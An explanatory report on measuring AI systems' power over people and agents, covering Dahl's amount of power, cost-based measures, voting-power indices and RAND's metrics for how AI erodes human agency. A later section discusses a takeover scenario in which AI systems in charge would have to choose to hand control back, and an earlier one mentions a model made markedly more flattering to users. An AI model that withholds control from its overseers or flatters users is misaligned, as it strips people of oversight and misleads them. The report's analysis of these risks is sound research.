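# Defining and Measuring the Power of AI Systems over People and Other Agents

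## Dahl's definition of power and its components

An AI system has power over a person when its actions change what the person does. A chatbot's advice may lead someone to buy one insurance policy rather than another, and a scheduling program may get a warehouse worker to start an hour earlier. AI systems can have the same kind of power over one another, and people have it over AI systems whenever an instruction changes what the software does. Philosophers and political theorists developed the vocabulary for such relations long ago, but they still disagree about much of it, including whether power is something an actor does to others or simply an ability. One of their definitions, from Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), is exact enough to yield a number. Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wanted a concept that a researcher could apply to a real legislature.

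Dahl starts with a man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right-hand side of the road. Every driver does, but nobody would say that the man has power over them. Dahl then describes a policeman at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead. The policeman orders all of it to turn, and it turns. The drivers do as they are told in both cases, but only the policeman changes what they do. Dahl therefore defines A's power over B as the degree to which A can make B act in a way that B would not have acted anyway. A measure of power needs what B would have done without A's act as a baseline, because otherwise the man on the corner would score 100 per cent.

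### The parts of a power relation

Dahl considers the statement that the President has power over Congress true but not very useful. A fuller statement includes the base of that power, which is the resources the President can draw on, such as patronage, the veto, a following among voters, and charm. The base has no effect until someone exploits it, and the means are the acts that do so, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses that the President can affect, such as whether Congress passes a bill or holds hearings. The respondents are the people whose behaviour is at stake, and their number also matters. Dahl's later encyclopedia article *Power* (1968) calls the set of respondents the "domain". This report uses the word in that sense from here on, although Dahl had used it loosely for the base in 1957.

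That leaves the amount, which Dahl labels M, from the German *Macht*:

M = P(response | act) − P(response | no act)

The first term is the probability that the respondent responds when the actor performs the act, and the second is the probability of the same response when the actor does not. In Dahl's illustration, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for one on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he does not. M is therefore 0.3 for that means and scope. A different appeal or bill would need its own pair of probabilities.

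Dahl's other example shows how changing only the means can change M. A student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl politely asks him to read it, and the chance stays the same, so M is zero. Dahl then threatens to fail him, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M is zero when the response is equally likely with or without the act, which statisticians call independence. M reaches its maximum of 1 when the actor always gets a response that would never have occurred otherwise.

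M can also be negative, down to −1. Dahl imagines a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn. The request always makes the son go swimming, though he would have stayed home if his father had said nothing. Dahl admits that people do not ordinarily call this power, but he keeps the negative values because such effects occur. An AI assistant would have negative M over users who distrust chatbots so much that they avoid whatever it recommends. The sign of M depends on which response the researcher chooses to count, and the formula does not include the actor's intention. Researchers can therefore calculate M for an AI system without settling the dispute over whether such systems intend anything.

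Dahl's components of power apply fairly easily to AI systems. The table illustrates them with an invented assistant, which answers people's questions in conversation, and an invented agent, which also acts through other software, for instance by sending emails or placing orders.

| Component | Assistant advising on insurance | Agent chasing a late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Users' trust, knowledge of their circumstances, a place on their phones | A company mailbox, a budget, authority to cancel orders |
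| Means | A recommendation, a warning, the order of a list | An email, a higher offer, a threat to cancel |
| Scope | Which insurer users choose, how much cover they buy | When the supplier ships, what it charges |
| Domain | The people who ask | The supplier's staff and any AI agents that answer for them |
| Amount (M) | Rise in the probability of choosing an insurer when the assistant recommends it | Rise in the probability of shipping by Friday when the agent threatens to cancel |

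A list of an agent's permissions describes the base of its power, but Dahl explains that it measures that power only indirectly. Researchers study bases and means because they expect differences in them to produce differences in how respondents behave. If researchers could observe the responses directly, they would not need the list to compare agents' power. For example, an agent with a large budget may still fail to get a delivery from a supplier whose factory has flooded.

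### Three conditions

Dahl sets three necessary conditions for a power relation, which are obvious but, he thinks, useful. One is that the actor's attempt must come before the response. At his imaginary XYZ Corporation, the president announces policies and the top officials comply at once. This looks like power until an investigator learns that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies first. The same mistake can occur with AI assistants. For example, a user mentions early in a conversation that she likes a particular insurer, the assistant recommends it, and she buys. Anyone who sees only the recommendation and the purchase will credit the assistant with a choice she had already partly made.

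There must also be some connection between actor and respondent. Dahl doesn't define "connection", but he values the condition as a quick way to rule out power. If the buyer never opened the chat, for example, the inquiry can stop. The third condition is that the probability of the respondent's action changes, which did not happen when Jones's teacher merely asked.

A difference between two recorded probabilities can still mislead. Suppose that an assistant recommends a certain insurer mainly to people with old cars, who already favour it. Buyers will then choose that insurer more often after a recommendation, even if the recommendation changes no one's choice. Dahl rules this out in the case of the student Jones by assuming that nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings has changed. In 1957 he deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation. Later, in *Power*,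 he called the causal relation the closest equivalent to power. True and spurious power are therefore as hard to tell apart as cause and correlation, and the most rigorous way to distinguish them is a proper experiment, which he noted political scientists could seldom run. An operator of an AI assistant can do so more easily, because it can decide at random which users receive a recommendation.

### A worked example, and the choice of baseline

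In a hypothetical case where an operator does that, 35 per cent of users to whom the assistant recommends insurer X choose it, compared with 20 per cent of users who see the same list of insurers with no recommendation. So M = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

Out of every thousand users who receive the recommendation, 350 follow it. That is the compliance rate, 35 per cent, and it is more than twice M. About 200 of the 350 would have picked X anyway, if the recommendation puts nobody off. (If it does put some people off, it must win over more than 150 others to leave the same net gain, and M alone cannot reveal the two flows.)

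"No recommendation" is only one possible baseline. Before the assistant existed, some of these people would have asked a human adviser, so their probability without the assistant depends on what the adviser would have said. In the table, the probability with the assistant stays at 0.35 and only the alternative changes. All the figures are invented.

| What the user would get instead | Probability of choosing X | M |
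|---|---|---|
| A list with no recommendation | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A human adviser who recommends X | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A more persuasive adviser who recommends X | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| A human adviser who recommends a rival | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the assistant's M of 0.05 over the first human adviser is the difference between their M values against a bare list, which are 0.15 for the assistant and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for the adviser. A human baseline compares two holders of power, so a small result does not show that either has little. The minus sign in the third row does not make it a case like Dahl's swimming son, because the assistant still makes X more likely to be chosen than a bare list does.

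The right baseline depends on the question. A regulator worried about steering would compare the assistant with a bare list of insurers, while a firm about to replace its human advisers with software would compare it with a human adviser. Even the bare list is not neutral, because some insurer has to come first. If that position sways users, the baseline already includes part of the assistant's power, and subtracting the baseline leaves that part out of the measurement.

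### Why the parts do not combine into one score

Dahl wanted a single measure that combined scope, number of respondents and change in probability, but he concluded that no satisfactory one existed. In his example, he can get each of ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather leave for New York, with a probability near one. The New Haven police can stop about half of the people who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thinks no one can say whether he or the police have more power until someone decides that students taking an examination and drivers moving their cars are in some sense comparable, and the concept of power doesn't determine whether they are.

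Scope is also hard to compare. If one father can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, and a neighbour can get his own son to bring him breakfast in bed, it makes little sense to say the first father has greater scope because he gets two responses instead of one. A stricter rule would call one actor's scope greater only if it included every response in the other's and at least one more. This rule sometimes works for software, since a new version of an agent may affect everything the old one did and more, but in most pairs of systems neither scope will contain the other. Comparisons also depend on who responds, since swaying 49 senators on federal aid to education is different from swaying 49 undergraduates.

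Of the components in Dahl's definition, only the probabilities have an inherent order. When two actors seek the same response from the same respondents, the one with the higher M, the change in probability an actor can produce, has more power. Dahl supposes there is a 0.6 probability that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will back an education bill. He cannot change this probability, but Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, can raise it to 0.8. Johnson therefore has more power than Dahl over those senators on that bill, but this does not show that he has more power over them on farm prices. Similarly, a claim that one AI assistant is more powerful than another is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour and the users. Later theorists included costs and built combined scores, but each score requires a choice of weights that M does not determine.

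*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical account of power and AI, also sorts power along three dimensions, which differ slightly from Dahl's. Degree is how substantial and robust the effects on a person are, ranging from which advertisements she sees to whether she lives or dies. Scope is the share of her life and choices that the effects reach. Concentration is how many people one actor has power over, and to what degree and over what scope in each case. Unlike M, degree takes stakes into account. An assistant that leads 15 per cent of users to switch insurers has the same M as one that leads 15 per cent of patients to refuse an operation, but hardly anyone would call their power equal.

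Lazar also counts effects that involve no response from the person affected. One actor can have power over another by changing her prospects directly, by altering her options, or by shaping her beliefs and desires. A program that rejects a loan application changes the applicant's prospects even if she goes on to behave exactly as before, in which case Dahl's measure is zero. Tiny effects on individuals can also matter when one actor has them on many people. Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate in which someone can influence each voter by a fraction of a per cent. An M of 0.002 over each of ten million voters comes to 20,000 expected votes, enough to decide a close election even though no single voter would notice the influence.

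### Whether an AI system can hold power

In 1957 Dahl confined the power relation to human beings, mostly because he thought they were a large enough subject. *Power* makes the restriction explicit, excluding a master's control of his dog and a scientist's power over nature through a nuclear reactor, but including one nation's threat to use the reactor as a bomb against another. M can be calculated without this restriction, because it requires an act, a response and two probabilities, and an AI system can supply the act. But a falling tree can also change what a driver does, so something more is needed before it makes sense to say that the system itself holds the power.

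Under Lazar's test, roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. A program that applies fixed rules fails, and the people it affects are really subject to whoever installed it. A system may pass if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that its designers cannot effectively control. Lazar stresses that passing requires much less than moral agency and implies nothing about sentience or consciousness. A system could exercise power over people without being an appropriate target of blame. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases.

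The argument depends on who has "effective control", and two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as an actor in society because it wields independent power. Deployed systems act without a human decision at each step, their makers often cannot reconstruct why a bad outcome occurred, and everyone else must respond to systems that no one can fully predict or control. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) finds that the provider of a companion chatbot holds the controlling power. The company determines how the system responds, can change this without the system's consent or resistance, and can end the companion. In February 2023, the company Luka removed sexual roleplay from its companion app Replika, and users described their companion as a different person afterward. In April 2025, OpenAI made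 its model GPT-4o markedly more flattering, then withdrew the change within days.

Lange has a good reply to the point about prediction. A provider can control the range of sentences a system produces without foreseeing any particular one, and a firm that cannot explain its model can still switch it off. However, users talked to the flattering GPT-4o for some days before OpenAI acted, and withdrawing the model did not undo whatever it had led them to do in that time. A provider may therefore control a product line without controlling the advice its system gives on a particular day.

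M helps to keep the two holders apart. Return to the invented insurance case and suppose that the operating firm adds a hidden instruction to favour insurer X, so that the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends X rises from 10 to 90 per cent. With the instruction, a user chooses X with probability 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.335. Without it, the probability is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.215. The firm's M over users is the difference, 0.12. That equals the firm's M over the assistant, 0.80, multiplied by the assistant's M over users, 0.15. (The multiplication holds only if the instruction reaches users through the recommendation alone, and if users respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever lies behind it.)

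If the instruction had made no difference to what the assistant recommended, the firm's M over users by that route would have been zero, while the assistant's recommendations would still have moved them by 0.15. Lazar's test treats the assistant as the firm's tool when the instruction changes its recommendations. When the instruction has no effect, the assistant becomes a plausible holder of power over that one choice, unless the firm has another effective way to control it, such as retraining. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the firm's effect on the AI system as well as the system's effect on people.

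### Power-to, and power that nobody uses

Everything so far concerns power-over, the ability to affect what others do. Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Dahl and Max Weber among theorists of power-over, and Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt among theorists of power-to. Some theorists regard power-over as one variety of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on other people, while others hold that "power" means different things in the two phrases. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept, since power-to also refers to social relations. Peter Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that people depend on one another but says this is a fact about society that doesn't change the concept of power as an ability.

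An AI agent that can write working software, rent servers and move money has a good deal of power-to, and we can say so without specifying whose behaviour it would change. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this kind of ability mathematically. The world is in one of a set of states, the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Power-to then depends on which later states the agent's actions can bring about, and the model need not include a respondent.

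An agent can also have either kind of power without using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads definitions like Dahl's as tying power to its actual exercise, which fits his examples but fits his formula somewhat less well. M compares how likely Jones is to comply with and without Dahl's threat, so it is 0.98 whether or not Dahl ever makes the threat. Unused power is hard to measure because records contain no responses to threats that nobody made. An investigator must either stage the act or infer its effect from similar cases.

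Power is harder to identify when people act on what they expect someone else wants. In *Power*, Dahl describes a senator who hopes for a judgeship and votes as he thinks the President would like, although the President has never said a word to him. If whoever acts first is the one exercising power, then the senator exercises power over the President, because his loyalty brings about the appointment. Dahl avoids this paradox by distinguishing having power from exercising it. The President has power if the senator attributes an intention to him and behaves accordingly, so the evidence for that power is the senator's beliefs. Dahl warns that this approach, carried far enough, could produce as many power structures as there are people with beliefs about one another.

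Changing the baseline makes some of these cases measurable. For example, job applicants might expect an AI screening program to reject any CV that lacks the phrases in the advertisement, and copy those phrases in before they apply. If the program never rejects anyone for leaving them out, a study of its rejections would not detect the effect of that expectation. A study could instead compare applicants who learn that software will read their CVs with applicants who learn that a person will. If 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second copy the phrases, the expectation of a screening program has an M of 0.30. M would also be 0.30 if the employer had only claimed to use such a program, but the employer would then hold all of the power.

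## Measures that add costs, coalitions and combined scores

A system that pays people to change their behaviour can have the same M as one that threatens them, because M is only the change in the probability of a response. The economist and game theorist Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that an adequate measure must also include both sides' opportunity costs, meaning what each gives up by choosing one course over another. In his terms, the *costs* of A's power are what A gives up to acquire or use power over B, and the *strength* of A's power is what B loses by refusing.

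In an invented example, two warehouses use different AI systems to get workers to start an hour early, and each system asks 100 workers. At each warehouse, 20 would have come early anyway and 70 do come, so M is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. One system offers a $30 bonus. The other warns that anyone who refuses will lose a shift worth $120 next week, and reassigning each lost shift costs the firm $10. Workers at the second warehouse have longer commutes, so persuading the same number of them to come early takes a larger loss.

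| | Bonus | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total cost to the firm | $2,100 | $300 |
| Cost per additional early start | $42 | $6 |
| Cost to a worker of refusing | $30 | $120 |

The firm pays the bonus to all 70 workers who come, including the 20 who would have come without it. The threat costs the firm money only when someone refuses.

By Harsanyi's two quantities, the threatening system has more power because it costs less to use and more to resist. The two quantities can also conflict. If the first firm raised its bonus to $1,000, its workers would lose more by refusing than the threatened workers do, but the firm would also pay far more. Anyone ranking the two systems would then have to decide how to weigh the cost of using a system against the cost of resisting it.

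Strength is a better measure of power through threats and offers than of power through advice. A user who ignores an assistant's recommendation of an insurer usually loses nothing, so the strength of the assistant's power is zero even if its M is 0.15. The cost figures in the example describe the firms' position, because both firms pay for their systems' influence. An AI agent with a fixed budget is closer to Harsanyi's A, because anything it spends on one supplier leaves less for the next.

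Harsanyi developed a different measure of strength for cases where each side can put pressure on the other, as when a buyer's agent can cancel an order and the supplier's agent can drop the customer. In *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), he tried to extend the measures of amount and strength to larger groups whose members can put pressure on one another.

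### Baldwin's dimensions

In *Power and International Relations*, the political scientist David Baldwin explains five dimensions of power: costs, scope, domain, means and weight. Weight, which he traces to Dahl, is the probability that A affects B's behaviour. For example, Baldwin says that a country with a 30 per cent chance of getting what it wants in trade talks is less powerful than one with a 90 per cent chance, other things being equal. Those other things must include the chance that the partners would have done what the country wanted anyway, because neither figure subtracts it.

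Baldwin counts costs more broadly than Harsanyi did, including what it costs B to comply as well as what it costs B to refuse. A worker who must pay $25 for childcare to start early, for example, bears a cost of complying that the $30 bonus only just covers. Some theorists credit A with more power if it can get B to do something costly. Others say A has power even if B never complies, as long as A can impose costs on B for refusing. M would be zero in that case.

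The remaining dimensions on the usual list are base, time and place. Baldwin discusses the base as power resources. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, he takes time and place from the international relations scholars Harold and Margaret Sprout, who held that any estimate of a state's capabilities needs a "policy-contingency framework", a statement of who is trying to get whom to do what, including when, where and by what means. For example, when an agent is chasing a late delivery, its threat to cancel may work on Monday, when another supplier could still fill the order, but fail on Thursday night, when it is too late to switch.

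The framework matters because a resource that helps in one situation can be useless or harmful in another. Baldwin compares a failed prediction of power to expecting a player to win at poker with a great bridge hand. Money, time and information are useful in many situations, but he finds no political resource that is nearly as flexible as money in a market. An AI agent's authority to cancel orders gives it power over suppliers who need the business, but not over a supplier with a waiting list. That authority may even hurt the agent if a supplier who expects cancellations serves steadier customers first.

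### Many possible acts and many possible responses

Dahl's formula compares one act with its absence and records whether one response occurs, but an AI agent usually has many acts to choose from, and people can respond in more than two ways. In notes on the online forum LessWrong, Gatlen Culp extends Dahl's concept to "multi-valued" means, where the actor picks from a range of acts, and to situations with several controllers. Culp describes the work as exploratory and partly abandoned, and warns that its derivations and proofs may be incomplete or wrong, so it is mainly useful as a guide to the difficulties.

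Several responses are the easier problem. Instead of subtracting one probability from another, a researcher can compare the whole distribution of responses after the act with the distribution without it. The simplest comparison is the total variation distance:

D = ½ × the sum, over all responses r, of |P(r | act) − P(r | no act)|

With only two possible responses, D is the absolute value of M. With more than two, D can detect effects that a single M would miss. For example, an assistant might warn users against insurer Y.

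| Insurer chosen | No warning | Warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |

A researcher who recorded only whether users chose X would find that M is zero. The distance is ½ × (0 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, so the warning must have changed the choices of at least 30 per cent of users.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance, is about 0.10 bits for the same table. If a random half of all users received the warning, one user's choice would carry that much information, on average, about whether that user had received it. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) uses this divergence to compare the actions a human and an AI system would each be likely to take, and to decide which of them acts. In a middle range of disagreement, a larger divergence makes the human more likely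 to act. The divergence there measures how differently the two would behave, but not how much either affects the other.

A distance between distributions also has no direction, so it would be 0.30 whether the assistant wanted users to leave Y or had tried to promote Y and failed badly. Like M, it doesn't account for how much each switch matters, so a researcher who wanted to weight the switches by importance would have to supply the weights.

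If an agent has several possible acts, there is a distance for each pair of acts. The largest distance shows how much difference the agent could make through its choice. The average over the acts it actually performs describes its exercised power, which may be much smaller.

Having several controllers complicates measurement because each one's M depends on what the others do. In a hypothetical case, two AI agents from different firms can each write to a supplier to press it to ship by Friday. The probability that it ships by then is 0.2 if neither agent writes, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.6 if both do. Each agent has an M of 0.3 when the other is silent but 0.1 when the other has already written. The two solo figures add up to 0.6, but together the agents raise the probability by only 0.4. Culp proposes comparative measures for such settings, called marginal, adversarial pairwise and coalition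 power.

Culp identifies three limits that remain in any measure built on Dahl's. First, the measure loses information when it represents a chain of means and responses. In a negotiation, for example, the supplier's reply to one email shapes the agent's next email, and a single M for the whole exchange does not show which message made the difference. Second, there is no principled way to compare scopes across domains, a problem Dahl also faced. Third, it is unclear which acts to include and whom to treat as the controller.

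### Voting power

One way to divide the credit between the two agents is to average each one's contribution across the orders in which they could act. Each adds 0.3 if it writes first and 0.1 if it writes second, for an average of 0.2, and the two averages sum to the joint effect of 0.4. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who applied it to committees in 1954 with the economist Martin Shubik.

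In a committee, a decisive, or winning, coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision by agreeing. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on members joining a coalition one at a time. A committee of n members has n! possible orders of joining, and in each order exactly one member is pivotal, turning a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) describes this as the chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition. Riker supposes that this position is attractive because whoever joins last can control how the winners divide the gains.

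The Banzhaf index ignores the order in which members join a coalition. In a group of n members, those other than a given member can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, counting the empty one, and that member's index is the fraction of these that would lose without the member and win with it. Dividing each member's index by the sum of all members' indices gives the normalised version, whose values add up to one. Nohn, in *Essays on Bargaining and Voting Power*, notes that theorists commonly define voting power as this ability to turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Bargaining power, by contrast, is the share of a prize that a player ends up with.

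A committee has three humans and two AI systems, each with one vote, and three votes pass a proposal. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Only one consists entirely of humans, and the other nine each include at least one AI system.

The count of nine out of ten would be the same for any two members of the committee, including two of the humans, so it does not show that the AI systems dominate. All ten coalitions include at least one human. Both indices give each member one fifth of the power, because the rules treat everyone alike, so the two AI systems together have two fifths.

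This changes if the AI systems always vote the same way, as two copies of one model might. They then act as a single voter with two votes, which leaves four voters. The pair is pivotal in the Shapley-Shubik orderings whenever it comes second or third, which is half the time. For the Banzhaf index, the three humans can form eight coalitions, and adding the pair turns the six that contain one or two humans from losing to winning. Each human is pivotal in two of the eight coalitions that the others can form, so the pair's normalised share is 6 ÷ (6 + 2 + 2 + 2), which is also one half.

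| | AI systems vote independently | AI systems always vote together |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of votes | 40% | 40% |
| AI share of power, Shapley-Shubik | 40% | 50% |
| AI share of power, normalised Banzhaf | 40% | 50% |
| Each human's share, on either index | 20% | 16.7% |

Game theorists call groups that commit in advance to acting together "a priori unions", and *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adds them to another power index. Blocs among the humans matter just as much. If the three humans always voted together, the AI systems would never be pivotal and so would have no voting power, even though they held 40 per cent of the votes.

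The unnormalised Banzhaf index is also a form of Dahl's M, where the response is the committee's decision. If every other member votes yes or no with equal probability, a proposal passes with probability 11/16 when one AI system votes yes and 5/16 when it votes no. The difference, 0.375, is that system's Banzhaf index. When the pair votes together, the probabilities are 7/8 and 1/8, a difference of 0.75.

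The equal probabilities are a large assumption. They suit someone designing a committee who doesn't yet know what it will vote on, but not a committee whose members have settled views or whose human members tend to follow the AI systems. Voting indices also give no power to anyone without a vote. For example, a committee might have five human members and an AI adviser, with each human voting yes with probability 0.7 when the adviser favours a proposal and 0.3 when it opposes one. If their votes are otherwise independent, a proposal passes with probability 0.837 when the adviser favours it and 0.163 when the adviser opposes it. The adviser has zero voting power, but its M over the decision is 0.674, compared with 0.375 for one AI member with a vote of its own.

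### RAND's coalition metrics

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) also uses decisive coalitions, here to track how much say humans keep as organisations hand decisions to AI. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their mix of humans and AI systems.

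Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive groups. In agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. The five-member committee shows how the metrics respond to each pathway.

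| Committee, deciding by majority | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three humans, after the loss of two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Four humans, one AI system | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Three humans, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two humans, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Disenfranchisement changes the number and size of the coalitions, and enfranchisement changes their composition. The last column falls much faster than the humans' voting power. It drops from ten to four when one AI system replaces a human, although the remaining humans still have 80 per cent of the power on either index, and it reaches zero when they have 40 per cent. The column is therefore a sensitive early warning but a poor measure of how much power has moved. It also stays at one when the two AI systems in the fourth row start voting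 together, even though this raises their share of the power from 40 to 50 per cent. Agenda control would not change any row of the table, because the same people would still settle every vote on whatever options reached them.

In the model, repeated changes of this kind end in a state where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and want institutions to monitor their distance from it. However, a country where one human dictator settles every question also has a single minimal decisive coalition, so identifying a loss of power to AI requires knowing who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

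The case for irreversibility also depends on more than the mathematics. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why humans might not recover control. AI systems in charge would have to decide to hand it back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. All three could apply even if an organisation still has many decisive coalitions, and none might apply if it has only one but keeps trained staff ready to step in. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test separately whether they could restore human decision-making. They also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

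Boudreaux also suggests simpler signs, including how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. These are easier to collect than a list of decisive coalitions, which few organisations could write down. But an override rate is one minus the compliance rate, so it has no baseline. It would fall if staff stopped checking the system's recommendations, but also if the recommendations improved until staff agreed with nearly all of them. Boudreaux says RAND is still working on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

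### The AI Power Disparity Index

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index that would show how AI is shifting power between major groups in society, starting with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. The index would not score AI systems. Kim and colleagues adopt a later definition by Dahl and a co-author that makes power a relation "among human actors", and they focus on the people and institutions that shape algorithms rather than on the power of the algorithms themselves. The definition also requires B's behaviour to change in a direction that suits A's wants, which rules out negative M.

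For each pair of groups, the index would describe A's power over B by six dimensions: bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A and cost to B. Degree is Dahl's amount, M, and the number of Bs would represent domain. The cost to B needs a clearer definition before anyone can score it, because Kim and colleagues define it as B's cost of complying in their text but as B's cost of refusing in their diagram. In the warehouse with the bonus, the worker who needs childcare would have a cost of complying of $25 and a cost of refusing of $30. A higher cost of refusing makes her more likely to come in early, while a higher cost of complying makes her less likely to.

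Kim and colleagues give examples of what the index might record. Technology companies' bases of power include money, data, computing power and expertise, and their means of influencing universities include hiring researchers and funding projects. Civil society can audit AI systems or take their makers to court. The degree of academia's power over the technology sector would depend on how far companies adopt academic teaching and research priorities. Kim and colleagues mention the number of press releases an actor issues as an indicator of its means of shaping the political agenda, but they concede that this count captures that ability only partly.

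To decide on the groups, indicators and data sources, they recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each one. Anonymity matters because the participants would have power over one another, and a charity's representative might otherwise defer to a professor or an executive from a large company. Organisers would recruit people through existing contacts, then seek out those this tends to miss, such as staff of small companies. Participants would first discuss freely whether the index makes sense at all. In later rounds, they would answer specific questions until their answers stopped changing.

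The 2025 paper covers the theoretical framework and contains no scores for any group. Developing a theoretical framework is the first of ten steps in a handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Later steps include selecting data, choosing weights and testing how sensitive the results are to those choices.

### Both proposals against Dahl's doubt

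Kim and colleagues share Dahl's doubt about a single scale. They call it "futile" to look for one absolute number for an entity's power over many different actors, and they warn that the dimensions may not be commensurable. But they also say that one could, in theory, combine the pairwise results into an overall profile for each actor. If that profile kept the dimensions apart, it would avoid Dahl's problem. If it combined them, the weights could determine the result. Suppose that experts score two actors from 0 to 10, giving a company 9 for bases and 3 for degree, and a government 4 for bases and 8 for degree. With equal weights the two actors tie, so giving either dimension more weight decides which actor ranks higher.

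| Weight on bases and on degree | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% and 70% | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Adding bases to degree can also count the same power twice. A company that uses its money to influence universities would score once for the money and again for the influence, and a company with equal influence but less money would score lower.

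Baldwin explains the lack of a common scale by comparing power with money. Prices let us add the value of a car to that of a haircut, but no comparable standard exists for adding the scope of power to its weight. Kim and colleagues hope that regulators will use their index much as American competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. That index adds the squares of firms' shares of the same market, whereas an index of AI power would have no such shared unit. Researchers who study states have long used composite scores to trace broad patterns in relations between major powers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* calls this kind of modelling a "theoretical artifice".

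RAND's metrics work better within a single institution, because they count the same thing each time. A hospital board could record the composition of its minimal coalitions every year and see whether humans were becoming less common in them. Moon and Boudreaux also want to compare changes across domains, and Dahl's doubt applies to those comparisons. Nine out of ten minimal coalitions might include an AI system both on a committee that allocates parking spaces and on one that approves organ transplants. The two situations would not be equally serious, but an average across all of a country's committees would treat them as if they were.

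Dahl writes, in a passage that Baldwin quotes, that the decision to treat two cases of power as comparable depends on the requirements of the research, as it does with animals, plants or atoms. A combined score can therefore be reasonable for a stated purpose, if its makers publish its weights and show how other weights would change the ranking. Some purposes need no combined score. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether technology companies' influence over university research is growing can measure the same responses from the same universities each year.

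## Where compliance-based measures fail

A compliance-based measure treats an AI system as more powerful the more often people agree with it or obey it. Agreement is the easiest response to record. The software behind an AI assistant can log every suggestion that users accept and every action they approve, so an operator may already have these figures. But the measure can overstate or understate power, because a system that changes nothing can score 100 per cent and one that largely determines what people choose can score zero.

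### Advice that matches what people would do anyway

A navigation app recommends a route for 1,000 journeys, and drivers take it on 900, a compliance rate of 0.90. On 792 of those journeys (88 per cent), the driver would have gone the same way without the app, so the app changed the other 108. If the app put nobody off a route they would otherwise have taken, its M is 0.90 − 0.792 = 0.108.

A rival app suggests unfamiliar shortcuts. Drivers follow its suggestions on 400 of 1,000 journeys, but without them they would have taken those routes on only 50. Its M is 0.35, more than three times the first app's, although its compliance rate is less than half as high. Either operator could find the baseline by withholding the recommendation on a random sample of journeys and recording which routes drivers take.

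Measuring obedience to a threat also requires a baseline, but the right one is less obvious. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagine a sentry who aims his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts. If he is a soldier who would obey any sentry, armed or not, they conclude that the sentry exercised no power. They use "power" only for compliance that comes from fear of a penalty, and they call the soldier's obedience "authority" because he finds the order reasonable by his own values. In Dahl's terms, the order has a high M, since the man would otherwise have kept walking, but the gun has an M of zero, since he would have halted without it. An AI program that sends warehouse workers a request to start early, with a warning about lost shifts, combines an order and a threat in the same way. To measure the effect of the warning, the employer would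 have to send some workers the same request without it.

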